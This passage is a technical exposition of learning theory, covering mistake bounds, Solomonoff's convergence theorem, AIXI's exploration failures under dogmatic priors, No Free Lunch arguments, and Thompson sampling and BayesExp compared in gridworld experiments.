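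Majority vote has a similar remedy, called the Weighted Majority algorithm. Instead of removing a hypothesis that was wrong, the learner halves its vote. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the total vote was wrong, so the total falls by at least a quarter. A hypothesis that has made k mistakes still has (1/2)^k of its original vote, and the total can't be less than that. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin give the resulting bound as about

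2.4 · (k + log₂ |H|),

where k is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes. For the 82 conjunctions, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes if the best conjunction makes two. If the best one makes none, the bound is 15, compared with 6 for the ordinary vote.

This bound holds even if every hypothesis is sometimes wrong, but it is weak if the best one is often wrong. If the best conjunction fails in 10% of trials, the bound allows the learner to fail in about 24% over a long run. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, improve the worst case by replacing the repeated halving with weights based on binomial coefficients. They derive these weights by extending the version-space argument. Given that the best hypothesis makes at most k mistakes, the learner can treat each hypothesis as many copies, one for every pattern in which those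 mistakes might occur, and let all the copies vote. For 82 conjunctions and k = 2, this reduces the limit from 20 mistakes to 12.

In batch learning, noise may leave no hypothesis that fits all the training examples. The learner can then choose the one with the fewest training errors. The CVUT course page notes that independent examples still limit the difference between a hypothesis's training error and its true error. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a formula for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most ε for every hypothesis in H at once if

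m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

For 82 conjunctions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 405 examples instead of 75. Halving ε now quadruples the number of examples, whereas it only doubled the number for a consistent hypothesis. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only limits the learner's error relative to that of the best rule in its class. If the best conjunction has a true error of 0.15, its training error is at most 0.25. The learner chooses a conjunction with a training error no higher than that, so the chosen conjunction's true error is at most 0.35.

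## Classification with every computable hypothesis

The guarantees for finite classes depend on |H|, the number of rules the learner considers. A learner that considers every computable rule has infinitely many, so log₂ |H| is infinite and those guarantees no longer apply. But the universal mixture gives each rule a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the rule's shortest program, so a guarantee can depend on the weight of the true rule instead of the number of rules.

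### The convergence bound

Ray Solomonoff proved the main result of this kind in 1978, for an observer who predicts a sequence without influencing it. Suppose a computable distribution μ produces the symbols x_1, x_2, … and the observer predicts each one with the universal mixture ξ. For each possible next symbol, take the difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give it, and square it. Hutter states the result for any finite set of symbols:

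Σ over t of E[ Σ over x of (ξ(x | x_1 … x_{t−1}) − μ(x | x_1 … x_{t−1}))² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

Here E is the average over the sequences that μ can produce, and the sum runs over infinitely many steps. If the observer uses M, the sum over programs, instead of ξ, the right-hand side grows by a constant that doesn't depend on μ.

For an environment with a 100-bit program, the limit is 69.3. If there are only two symbols, the limit for each one is half that, or 34.7. On average, the observer's probability for that symbol can therefore be off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 3,470 steps. Because the infinite sum is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1, but the bound does not show when the large errors occur.

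The proof starts from the dominance condition described earlier. Since μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)) in the mixture, for every sequence

ξ(x_1 … x_n) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x_1 … x_n).

Dividing by ξ and taking logarithms gives ln(μ/ξ) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 for the whole sequence. By the chain rule, this logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for the individual steps. At each step, by a standard inequality, the sum of the squared differences is at most the average of ln(μ/ξ) under μ. Adding up the steps gives the bound.

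The same argument works for any mixture, with ln(1/w_μ) on the right-hand side. In the earlier example with three candidates, "always 1" was true and had a starting weight of 1/2, so the total is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The actual total is about 0.29, most of it from the second step, when the hypothesis "alternates" was still possible.

PAC guarantees require independent examples from one fixed distribution. Here μ's probabilities can depend on earlier examples and change over time, as long as a program computes them.

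Accurate probabilities also lead to good decisions. Suppose each guess has a loss between 0 and 1. Let L_μ be the expected total loss of an observer who knows μ, and L_ξ that of one who uses the mixture. Hutter gives the bound, up to a constant in K(μ), as

L_ξ − L_μ ≤ 2 · ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 · √(L_μ · ln 2 · K(μ)).

Suppose the symbols follow a 100-bit rule, but chance makes 10% of them unpredictable. Over 10,000 steps, the observer who knows the rule makes about 1,000 errors, and the other makes at most 665 more. Over a million steps, the other makes at most about 5,400 more, so the upper limit on its extra error rate falls from 6.7% to 0.5%.

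### Predicting only the labels

An online classifier with full feedback sees an object, then its label, then the next object, and so on. It could treat this as one sequence, but the distribution μ must then describe how the objects are generated as well as how they are labelled. If the source takes 10,000 bits to describe and the labelling rule takes 200, the bound is based on about 10,200 bits, even though only the label predictions are scored.

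The objects themselves may be unpredictable. Coin tosses add little to K(μ), since a very short program computes their probabilities. Photographs chosen by a person add much more, because μ has to include the person's habits. If no program can compute the objects' probabilities, the theorem does not apply.

Hutter avoids this by giving each program the objects on an extra tape:

M(c_1 … c_n ‖ o_1 … o_n) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all p for which U(p, o_1 … o_n) begins with c_1 … c_n.

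A program has to print c_n before it reads o_{n+1}. Like the actions in AIXI's mixture, the objects are now inputs without probabilities. The convergence bound holds for every sequence of objects, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the labels' probabilities from the objects. In the example, this length is 200 bits instead of 10,200.

Hutter states this extension without proof, but the earlier proof also applies here because, for any fixed sequence of objects, the mixture still gives the labels at least 2^(−K(μ)) times their true probability, up to a constant factor.

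If the rule is deterministic and there are two classes, we can also bound the number of errors. An agent that guesses the more probable class is wrong only when it gave the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so each error adds at least 1 bit of logarithmic loss. The total loss is at most K bits plus a constant, so the number of errors is at most K plus a constant. This resembles the bound for majority vote, with the complexity of the true rule in place of log₂ |H|.

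With ten yes-or-no features, majority vote over all possible rules can make 1,024 errors, whichever rule is true. The universal agent also considers all these rules, but its error limit depends on the length of the shortest program that computes the true rule. If that program is 50 bits long, the limit is about 50 errors. If the rule has no pattern, the program has to list the classes of all 1,024 objects, and the limit is no lower than for majority vote.

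Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, examine an observer who uses the ordinary mixture for a single sequence even though only the labels have a pattern. They show that the observer can still learn any computable pattern in the labels, provided it rescales the probabilities at each step to sum to one. Without rescaling, the prediction can fail for very simple patterns. An agent that only guesses the more probable label is unaffected, because rescaling doesn't change which label that is. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) continues research on this problem.

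The order of the examples may also carry no information, as with a box of labelled photographs. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* gives a universal distribution for an unordered set of ordered pairs, used to predict the second element of a pair from the first. It also gives a convergence theorem for this distribution.

### How AIXI could learn from examples

A classifier based on M is designed to predict labels. AIXI is designed only to maximize reward, so it must also learn that labels are useful. Hutter examines this in the environment described earlier, which mixes labelled examples (z, v), each pairing an object with a correct label, and queries (z, ?). In the percept-first order, the agent answers z_t with a_t, and r_{t+1} is 1 if a_t is correct and 0 otherwise.

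The correct pairs form a relation R, and the environment never sends a wrong pair. An object can have several correct labels. Hutter's example has 18 objects that differ in size, colour and shape, and "small", "red" and "square" are all correct answers for a small red square.

To simplify the analysis, Hutter also rewards answers to labelled pairs. The agent can earn these rewards by repeating the label it has just seen, so it can't learn from them alone how to answer a query.

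AIXI has to learn the relation R and how R relates to the rewards. According to Hutter, the labelled pairs are enough to learn R. The programs with the most weight are the short ones that print the observations received so far. To stay short after many pairs, a program has to use the regularities in them, much as a compression program gives common symbols short codes. Hutter therefore expects the programs with the most weight to contain a description of R, whatever rewards the agent has received.

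The agent then only has to learn from the rewards that an answer earns 1 when it forms a correct pair with the object. A program that already contains R needs a short extension to express this, and the length of the extension doesn't depend on how complex R is. Hutter concludes that the rewards need to supply only a constant amount of information. He doesn't estimate the constant, so "few rewards" could mean three or several hundred.

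If the environment sends only queries, the agent has to get all its information about R from rewards. Suppose R takes 1,000 bits to describe and each object has one of 32 equally common labels. The label in a labelled pair supplies up to 5 bits about R, so the agent would need at least 200 pairs. A reward of 0 or 1 supplies at most 1 bit, so it would need at least 1,000 queries. Early rewards supply less, because a random guess is right only once in 32 times and its reward supplies about 0.2 bits on average. At that rate, 1,000 bits would take about 5,000 queries.

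Hutter proves only some of the steps in this account.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| An agent that knows μ and follows the planning rule gets the highest expected reward | Follows from the definition |
| AIXI's predictions of the percepts it actually receives approach the true probabilities | Proved |
| The dominant programs contain a description of R | Informal argument, which assumes that the agent's actions don't disturb the coding |
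| A constant amount of reward information is enough to use R | Informal argument |
| AIXI answers nearly as well as an agent that knows μ | Expectation, under a further condition on the environment that Hutter does not specify |

The convergence theorem supports the claim that AIXI learns to predict labels when the environment supplies them, but it doesn't establish that AIXI will give those labels as answers. Hutter acknowledges that a bound like the one on L_ξ − L_μ cannot hold for active agents in general.

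### The No Free Lunch objection

The No Free Lunch theorems appear to rule out a universal classifier. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a simple version before replying to it. In their setup, a function f gives each object in a finite set X of n objects its true label. The learner sees the labels of some objects, the training set, and has to label all the others, knowing in advance which objects it will be tested on. Its loss is the proportion of test objects it labels wrongly.

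If all functions f are equally probable, every learner has the same expected loss, whatever the training set:

(number of labels − 1) / (number of labels).

With two labels this is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. This is because, as in the earlier example with three-bit sequences, exactly half of the functions that fit the training labels assign label 1 to any given test object.

Lattimore and Hutter reject the assumption that all functions are equally probable. Under that assumption, someone who had seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years would have no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow. They instead weight the functions by the universal mixture, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. They then prove that some learner has an expected loss below 1/2 when all but a fixed number of objects are in the training set and the total number of objects is large enough.

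They call this result "extremely weak". The advantage in their proof comes from the single function that gives every object label 1. This function keeps a fixed share of the weight however many objects there are, so a learner that has seen only 1s gains by guessing 1. Unequal weights don't always give a learner an advantage, since some non-uniform distributions still give every learner the same loss.

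### A classifier that chooses the simplest labelling

Lattimore and Hutter's stronger result is about a learner called A*, which chooses the simplest labelling of all n objects that agrees with the training labels. The complexity of a labelling, KM(f; X), is −log₂ of the weight that M gives to the labels when the objects are on the extra tape. They introduce A* because a limit on the number of online errors doesn't show when the errors will occur, and in batch learning the feedback stops after training.

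The result requires a random training set. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin for each object and puts the object in the training set with probability θ. Apart from small corrections, the loss of A* is then less than

(2 · KM(f; X) + KM(X) + c) / (n · (1 − θ) · log₂(1/(1 − θ))),

where KM(X) is the complexity of the list of objects and c is a constant.

The proof uses the fact that no short program can print the results of the tosses. Suppose A* labels many test objects wrongly. Comparing its labels with the true ones reveals these errors. Each error identifies an object outside the training set, because A* labels every training object correctly, and this saves log₂(1/(1 − θ)) bits in describing the tosses. The two lists of labels take at most 2 · KM(f; X) bits, since the labels from A* are at least as simple as the true ones. If the total savings exceeded the bits needed for these lists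 and the other terms in the numerator, the description would be shorter than a random record allows, so the number of errors is limited.

For example, suppose there are a million objects, 5% of them are in the training set, the labelling takes 500 bits, and KM(X) and c total 1,000 bits. The numerator is then 2,000, and the loss is at most about 2.8%. If there are fewer than about 28,000 objects and the other numbers stay the same, the limit is above 100% and is useless. Lattimore and Hutter estimate that each of the constants is around 100 to 500 for a natural machine. They also prove a version that replaces KM(X) with 2 · (log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n), which is about 48 bits for a million objects, so a complicated collection of objects need not weaken the guarantee.

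A badly chosen training set can make A* fail even when the rule is very simple. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the objects are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If the training set is the eight strings that begin with 0, all the training labels are 0. The simplest labelling is then probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight test objects. A training set chosen by coin tosses would almost certainly include strings with both labels. With only 16 objects, the choice of machine could still affect the result, but Lattimore and Hutter expect this effect to disappear with more than 1,000.

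The theorem also assumes two labels and a deterministic rule. Lattimore and Hutter believe a similar approach would work when labels involve chance, but they do not prove it.

### What the reply assumes

A* does well only if the true labelling is much simpler than a list of n random labels, and hardly any labellings are. Of all the ways to assign one of two labels to each of 1,000 objects, fewer than one in 2^100 have a description at least 100 bits shorter than the list of labels. Lattimore and Hutter consider learning the others no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. They do not claim that A* beats other learners on average over all functions, which the No Free Lunch theorem rules out.

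A preference for simple rules must therefore increase the loss on some other rules, but the increase can be tiny. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) discusses the 2^128 functions of seven yes-or-no features. In its experiments, a neural network and a learner restricted to simple hypotheses both did better than chance on the simpler functions. Fewer than 2^28 functions have descriptions shorter than 28 bits. Even if a learner made no errors on these, its average loss on the other functions would be only about 2^(−101) above 1/2.

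*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that a preference for simple labels is enough for learning when the data have low complexity. Whether they do is an empirical question. The success of science is evidence that many problems have simple rules, but relying on that evidence for the next problem assumes that the future will resemble the past.

Learning is sometimes possible without simple rules. If the same thousand objects keep returning, an agent can memorize their labels even if the labels have no pattern. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) places conditions on the sequence of objects instead of on the labelling rule. When the conditions hold, the long-run average loss can approach zero for any labelling rule. This does not help in Lattimore and Hutter's setting, where every test object is new. Hanneke also argues that no statistical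 test can reliably determine whether a given process permits such learning, so this approach also relies on an assumption the agent cannot check.

The choice of universal machine matters most when there are few examples. In the example with a million objects, switching to a machine on which the labelling takes 500 more bits raises the limit on the loss from 2.8% to about 4.3%. In the cell experiment, which has only eight trials, the rules "protein 1 is active" and "protein 1 is active and protein 2 is not" both fit the data, and a designer could make either one the shorter by choosing a suitable machine. Hutter concedes that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. He suggests giving the agent all existing scientific knowledge as extra input, so that there is enough data to outweigh the choice of machine, but he doesn't know whether a more elegant solution exists.

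No program can compute A* or the universal mixture exactly. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression software to approximate the complexities. But any substitute that runs on a computer will make infinitely many errors on some computable rule. For any program that guesses the labels of objects numbered 1, 2, 3, …, there is a rule that gives each object the opposite of the program's guess. A second program can compute this rule by running the first one, so the rule is computable, and the first program gets every label wrong.

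## What it means to learn when actions change what is seen

A classifier with full feedback can count its errors, and a limit on that count shows that it learns. An agent whose actions determine what it sees may do badly without ever noticing an error, because it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Researchers use several definitions of learning for such agents, and an agent can satisfy some but not others.

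The two buttons from the planning example are enough to separate the definitions. Button A always gives a reward of 0.6. Button B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. Consider three agents:

- The loyal agent always presses A.
- The contrary agent tries B once and then stays with whichever button is worse.
- The testing agent tries B once and then stays with whichever button is better.

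### Behaviour that depends on experience

Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel (2015), in *Framework for learning agents in quantum environments*, ask only that the agent's behaviour depend on its history. In symbols, there must be two histories h and h′, a percept x and an action a for which

π(a | h, x) ≠ π(a | h′, x).

This is close to Železný's remark that dependence on past experience is the first sign of learning. The contrary and testing agents both show this dependence, but the loyal agent does not.

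Dunjko and colleagues describe their condition as a bare minimum, which an agent can meet without being a good learner. They doubt that anyone can rank learners independently of the task, so they compare agents only on a fixed family of environments, using either a function that scores each history or an average such as the probability of a reward at step t.

Taken literally, the formula also admits a traffic light on a timer, because the light's output depends on how many steps have passed. The verbal version excludes it by requiring that behaviour can change under stimulus from the environment.

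*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (David Abel and co-authors, 2023) treats learning as an implicit search. It chooses a set of basic behaviours and describes the agent as switching among them in response to its history. The agent stops learning if, from some step on, it follows just one of these behaviours forever. If it never settles, it is a continual learner.

If the set of behaviours is {always A, always B}, the loyal agent has settled from the start, and the other two settle after one press. An agent that tests B at presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise presses A, never settles. Retesting B is a waste if B can't change, but sensible if someone might repair it. Whether an agent settles also depends on the chosen set. If the set includes this agent's behaviour, the agent has settled from the start.

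Plasticity, a later measure from Abel and colleagues, is the directed information from percepts to actions, so it gives an amount rather than a yes or no. If a fair coin has decided whether B pays, the first press of B gives one bit of information. That bit determines the next press of the contrary and testing agents, so both score 1 bit. The loyal agent and the traffic light score 0.

The 2025 definition also applies to any chosen stretch of time. If we count only percepts after the first test of B, the contrary and testing agents score 0, since nothing they see can change their actions any more. Plasticity can therefore show that an agent has stopped responding, but not whether it has settled on the right button.

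### Accurate predictions along the agent's path

Another definition requires the agent's predictions to become accurate. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states the strongest result of this kind. For every policy π, and every environment μ among the candidates in the mixture ξ,

V^π_ξ(history) − V^π_μ(history) → 0

with probability 1, along the history that π and μ produce together. The agent learns what its own policy is worth.

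The proof begins with dominance, which implies that the mixture's predictions of the whole future approach the true ones. The earlier prediction bound covered only the next symbol. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 at every remaining step is worth 1, two values can't differ by more than the largest difference between the probabilities of any future event. So if the mixture's probability for every future event is within 0.01 of the true probability, its value is also within 0.01 of the true value.

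The theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. Suppose an agent gives B a 1% chance of paying and discounts rewards with γ = 0.9. Pressing A forever is worth 0.6. Trying B once and then choosing the better button is worth

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.6,

or about 0.54, so the agent presses A. It predicts each reward of 0.6 correctly, and it values its own policy correctly. Both hypotheses about B make the same prediction for A, so its belief that B pays stays at 1% for as long as it lives. If B does pay, the agent earns 0.6 per step instead of 1, and no percept ever gives it a reason to reconsider. It would have tried B only if it had given B at least a 13% chance.

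### Value that approaches the best achievable

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class, the gap

V*_μ(history) − V^π_μ(history)

goes to zero along the agent's own history. Of the three agents, only the testing agent achieves this whether or not B pays.

Since histories involve chance, the gap can vanish in several senses. Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap goes to zero with probability 1. Under optimality in mean, the expected gap goes to zero. Under weak asymptotic optimality, the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1. The table compares three patterns in which the gap is always either 0 or 1.

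| When the gap is 1 | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | no | yes |
| At each step t with probability 1/t, independently | no | yes | yes |
| From step 2^k to step 2^(k+1) − 1 with probability 1/k, independently for each k | no | yes | no |

In the last pattern, bad stretches become rarer but never cease, and each one takes up half of the agent's life so far.

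Even the weaker versions require the agent to keep exploring forever. A farmer, for example, might have a steady income in one valley while the pass to a richer valley is closed. The pass may open in any year, and the farmer can only find out by walking it to the end. Leike builds a class of environments like this, one for each possible opening date and one in which the pass never opens. An agent that stops checking after some date fails in every environment where the pass opens later, so it has to keep checking, even though every walk is wasted if the pass never opens.

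Each walk must also cover the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a small share ε of the remaining discounted weight. Under some ways of discounting, this horizon grows with the agent's age. If the reward at step k has weight 1/k², an agent at step 1,000 must look another 1,000 steps ahead to cover even half of the remaining weight. Exploration then takes up a fixed share of the agent's life, however old it is.

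Leike cites two results by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that follow from such considerations. No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in that class.

### Regret and the two doors

Regret measures the total loss instead of the final state. After m steps it is

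R_m(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[r_1 + … + r_m under π′] − E[r_1 + … + r_m under π],

where both expectations are for the environment μ and there is no discounting. A class is learnable if some policy has an average regret R_m/m that goes to zero in every environment in the class. For the three agents, counting only rewards from presses, the regret after m presses is as follows.

| Agent | If B pays 1 | If B pays 0 |
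|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 0.4m | 0 |
| Contrary | 0.4(m − 1) | 0.6m |
| Testing | 0 | 0.6 |

The testing agent loses at most 0.6 over its lifetime. With k slot machines that pay at random, regret must grow with the number of pulls, m, but it can grow as slowly as √(km), up to a constant factor. For ten machines and a million pulls, √(km) is about 3,200, or 0.3% of the pulls.

In a Markov decision process with S states and A actions, the worst-case regret after m steps grows at least as fast as √(SAdm). Here d, the diameter, measures how many steps the agent needs on average to get from one state to another. This lower bound is larger when mistakes are harder to recover from. If a mistake makes recovery impossible, d is infinite.

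Suppose an agent stands before two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent cannot return through either. Nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which.

| Choice | Regret if the left door is the trap | Regret if the right door is the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Left | m | 0 |
| Right | 0 | m |
| Left with probability p | p · m | (1 − p) · m |

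The two regrets in each row add up to m, so every policy has a regret of at least m/2 in one of the two environments. More computing power can't help, because the agent must choose before it receives any information. Both environments are computable, so the class of all computable environments isn't learnable in this sense.

Strangely, every policy is asymptotically optimal in this class of environments. Once a door has closed behind the agent, all its actions have the same value, so the gap between its policy's value and the optimal value is zero, and even an agent in the trap is acting optimally.

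In richer classes of environments, the definition of asymptotic optimality pushes agents into traps. Any untried action might lead to a higher reward, so an agent that is to become optimal in every environment has to try them all. A cautious person who never tastes unknown mushrooms, for example, fails the definition. Leike credits Toby Ord with the resulting dilemma that, where mistakes are permanent, an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

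### When mistakes can be repaired

Leike proves that asymptotic optimality in mean does imply vanishing average regret if the environment is recoverable. This condition compares an agent that has behaved optimally up to step t with one that has behaved as badly as possible. If both act optimally from then on, the difference between their expected future values must go to zero as t grows:

max over π of | E[V*_μ(history to t) under the optimal policy] − E[V*_μ(history to t) under π] | → 0.

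The theorem also requires discount weights that stay positive, never increase, and give an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age.

Whether an environment is recoverable in this sense depends on how the agent discounts future reward, as well as on whether it can return from a mistake. Suppose that after a mistake the agent needs three steps without reward to return to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. With a constant discount factor of γ = 0.9, it loses 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the future value at any age, so the environment isn't recoverable. With the weights Leike suggests, e^(−√t)/√t, the agent looks further ahead as it ages, and it loses only about 1.5% at step 10,000 and 0.15% at step one million.

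Where mistakes are permanent, discounting can cause linear regret even for an agent that knows the environment. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 now followed by nothing is worth more than nothing now followed by 0.9 forever. The agent takes the 1 and then gets 0.9 less than it could have at every later step.

Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality in mean. An agent choosing between a machine that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0 might pull the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses a total of only 20 over the first million pulls, but the gap in value at those steps doesn't shrink to zero.

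### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI explores when it expects the information to bring more reward than it loses by exploring. Laurent Orseau proved that this isn't enough exploration for asymptotic optimality in the class of all computable environments. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment μ with two actions. The safe action always brings a reward of 1/2. The exploring action leads into a corridor without rewards, and if the agent enters at step t, the corridor is long enough to contain all but 1/t of the remaining discount weight.

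Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely many times. Each time, its policy would be worth at most 1/t. AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value becomes accurate, so at these moments the estimate would have to approach zero. But μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below its starting weight w. Since the safe action is worth 1/2 in μ, AIXI must expect at least w/2 from the best policy, which is the one it follows. Its estimate therefore cannot approach zero, so AIXI enters the corridor only finitely many times.

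A second environment could be identical to μ until some step after that last visit, and from then on give a reward of 1 for the exploring action. This environment is also computable, because its program needs only one extra number, the step at which the change occurs. AIXI has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, so it keeps receiving 1/2 at each step when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

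The proof holds for any prior that gives every computable environment some weight. It shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring, though this could happen after a long and thorough search. Leike and Hutter showed that with an unlucky prior, AIXI may never begin such a search.

### Priors that prevent exploration

A "dogmatic prior" can keep an agent following any computable policy π. For each candidate environment ν, it adds a copy that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. It assigns a total weight of ε to the original mixture and 1 − ε to the copies.

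Let ε be 0.01 and let π be "always press A", which is worth 0.6. Pressing B is worth at most

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.

The agent presses A even if the original mixture is almost certain that B gives a reward of 1. Experience can't correct this, because while the agent presses A, each copy makes the same predictions as its original and the odds stay at 99 to 1. The agent deviates from π only if it expects a value of 0.01 or less from continuing to follow it.

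This prior corresponds to a choice of universal machine, and the machine need not look strange. It can imitate the ordinary machine with only 7 extra bits, because 2^(−7) is just below 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain π, so it is short if π is simple. Requiring natural machines to have short interpreters for one another therefore doesn't clearly exclude this machine. For an observer who only predicts, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike points out that AIXI has no comparable protection, because it may never collect the observations that would correct a bad prior.

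The dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even at a task that requires no exploration. Suppose the agent predicts bits, and π is a policy that gets only every third bit right. With π as its dogma, AIXI receives an average reward of 1/3 per step, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI avoids this only if it considers no reward after the next one, because the threat of later punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

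Another of their priors makes AIXI indifferent between actions. On the corresponding machine, every program begins with a string of random bits that scrambles the agent's first m − 1 actions. All such strings are equally probable, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. If only rewards from the first m steps count, every policy is optimal.

Other standards of optimality don't show whether AIXI is a good agent. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because wherever a second policy acts differently from the first, some environment rewards the first policy's action forever and punishes the second's.

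Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure ranks policies, and AIXI ranks first if it uses the same prior as the measure. If the measure uses a different prior, AIXI can score close to zero while another policy scores close to one. Under some priors, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. Leike concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a prior, which challenges Hutter's expectation that it would be universally optimal.

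Restricting the class of environments a Bayesian agent considers can keep a dogmatic prior from trapping it. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit and every environment in the class is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, in which the agent keeps returning to its starting state whatever it does. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in this class.

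### Agents that keep exploring

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems. The agent explores by drawing one candidate environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and following the best policy for that candidate for one effective horizon. It then draws again.

The agent that gives B a 1% chance of paying would draw the hypothesis "B pays" once in every hundred draws on average. If γ is 0.9, the effective horizon for a share ε of 1% is 44 steps. If the agent draws again every 44 steps, it tests B after roughly 4,400 steps on average, whereas the Bayesian agent never does.

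Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, with no special condition on the discounting. A candidate that predicts too much reward is refuted when the agent follows its policy and the reward doesn't come. A candidate that predicts too little may survive while the agent follows its policy, but it loses weight when the agent draws a better candidate and earns more than the first one predicted. This reasoning can be turned into a proof for deterministic environments. When rewards involve chance, a shortfall may be bad luck, so the proof needs other methods.

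The policy isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because once it starts a useless walk it continues until the next draw. Its average regret goes to zero in recoverable environments, under the same discounting conditions as before.

Thompson sampling can also waste a lot of reward at the start. Suppose one machine always pays 0.99, and one of a hundred others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over a hundred pulls, an agent that stays with the known machine earns 1 less than it would have by always playing the best one. If Thompson sampling draws a new hypothesis after every pull, it tries about fifty worthless machines before it finds the best one, and earns about 50 less.

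Lattimore's BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. The agent calculates how far it could expect the entropy of its weights to fall over the next effective horizon if learning were its only goal. If this expected fall, called the information gain, is above a threshold ε_t, the agent explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of its reward-seeking policy. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

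For the agent with a 1% belief in B, one press would settle the question and gain about 0.08 bits. BayesExp presses B as soon as the threshold falls below that. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age and the threshold falls slowly enough. Because it explores in bursts chosen to gain information, it can also learn the value of policies it doesn't intend to follow, whereas Thompson sampling tests only policies that are best for some candidate.

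An agent can also explore through optimism, as in Sunehag and Hutter's work, by acting on the most favourable hypothesis consistent with its experience. With the two buttons, it assumes that B gives reward and presses it. If B does give reward, the agent has found the best policy, and if not, it has refuted the hypothesis. An agent that wrongly assumed B gave no reward might never press it and so never correct the error.

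Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly asymptotically optimal, but *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes it that way. None of these methods avoids traps. For example, an optimistic agent facing a row of closed doors opens the one that might hide the largest reward, even if it might also hide a trap.

### The gridworld experiments

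The theorems concern behaviour in the limit, so an agent can waste any finite number of steps and still satisfy them. Aslanides and colleagues therefore used the AIXIjs software to compare the agents in a small maze.

The maze was a 10 × 10 grid, and the agent started in the top left corner. It could move in four directions or stand still. Its observation was four bits, one for each neighbouring tile, showing whether that tile was a wall. The agent received a reward of −1 for stepping on an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile held a dispenser, which looked like an empty tile but gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent there. The best policy was to find this tile and stay on it.

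In most experiments, the agents planned six steps ahead, sampled 600 possible futures for each decision and discounted with γ = 0.99. All of them started with equal weights on their hypotheses, and the scores were averages over 50 runs. Even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has 2^36, or about 70 billion, versions, so the agents could not work from a complete list of possible mazes. They used one of two models instead. In the location model, the agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. In the tile model, it was uncertain about each tile separately, including whether it was a wall.

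The Bayesian agent explored much more of the maze with the tile model than with the location model. With the location model, the agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. With the tile model, other tiles might still hold better dispensers, so it has a reason to keep looking. Aslanides and colleagues say that the agent performed significantly better with the tile model, but according to a caption in Aslanides's thesis, it earned a lower average reward because it kept exploring. With either model, exploration almost stopped after about 150 steps. In a 20 × 20 maze with more than one dispenser, the Bayesian agent settled at a poor one and never found the better one, as an agent does when it decides that its current policy is good enough.

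Thompson sampling usually did worse than the Bayesian agent, even though it has the better guarantee. In Aslanides's experiments, none of its 50 runs found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. The agent samples a hypothesis that places the dispenser on one tile, walks to that tile and waits there until it samples again. Most of the waiting is useless, because a working dispenser gives no reward twice in a row only one time in 16. If the tile is more than six steps away, the reward is beyond the planner's range and the agent does nothing useful.

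Thompson sampling needs less computation than an agent that plans with a mixture of environments, because it plans with only one. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and looked ten steps ahead, the difference in their performance narrowed. Thompson sampling also did much better than Q-learning with occasional random actions.

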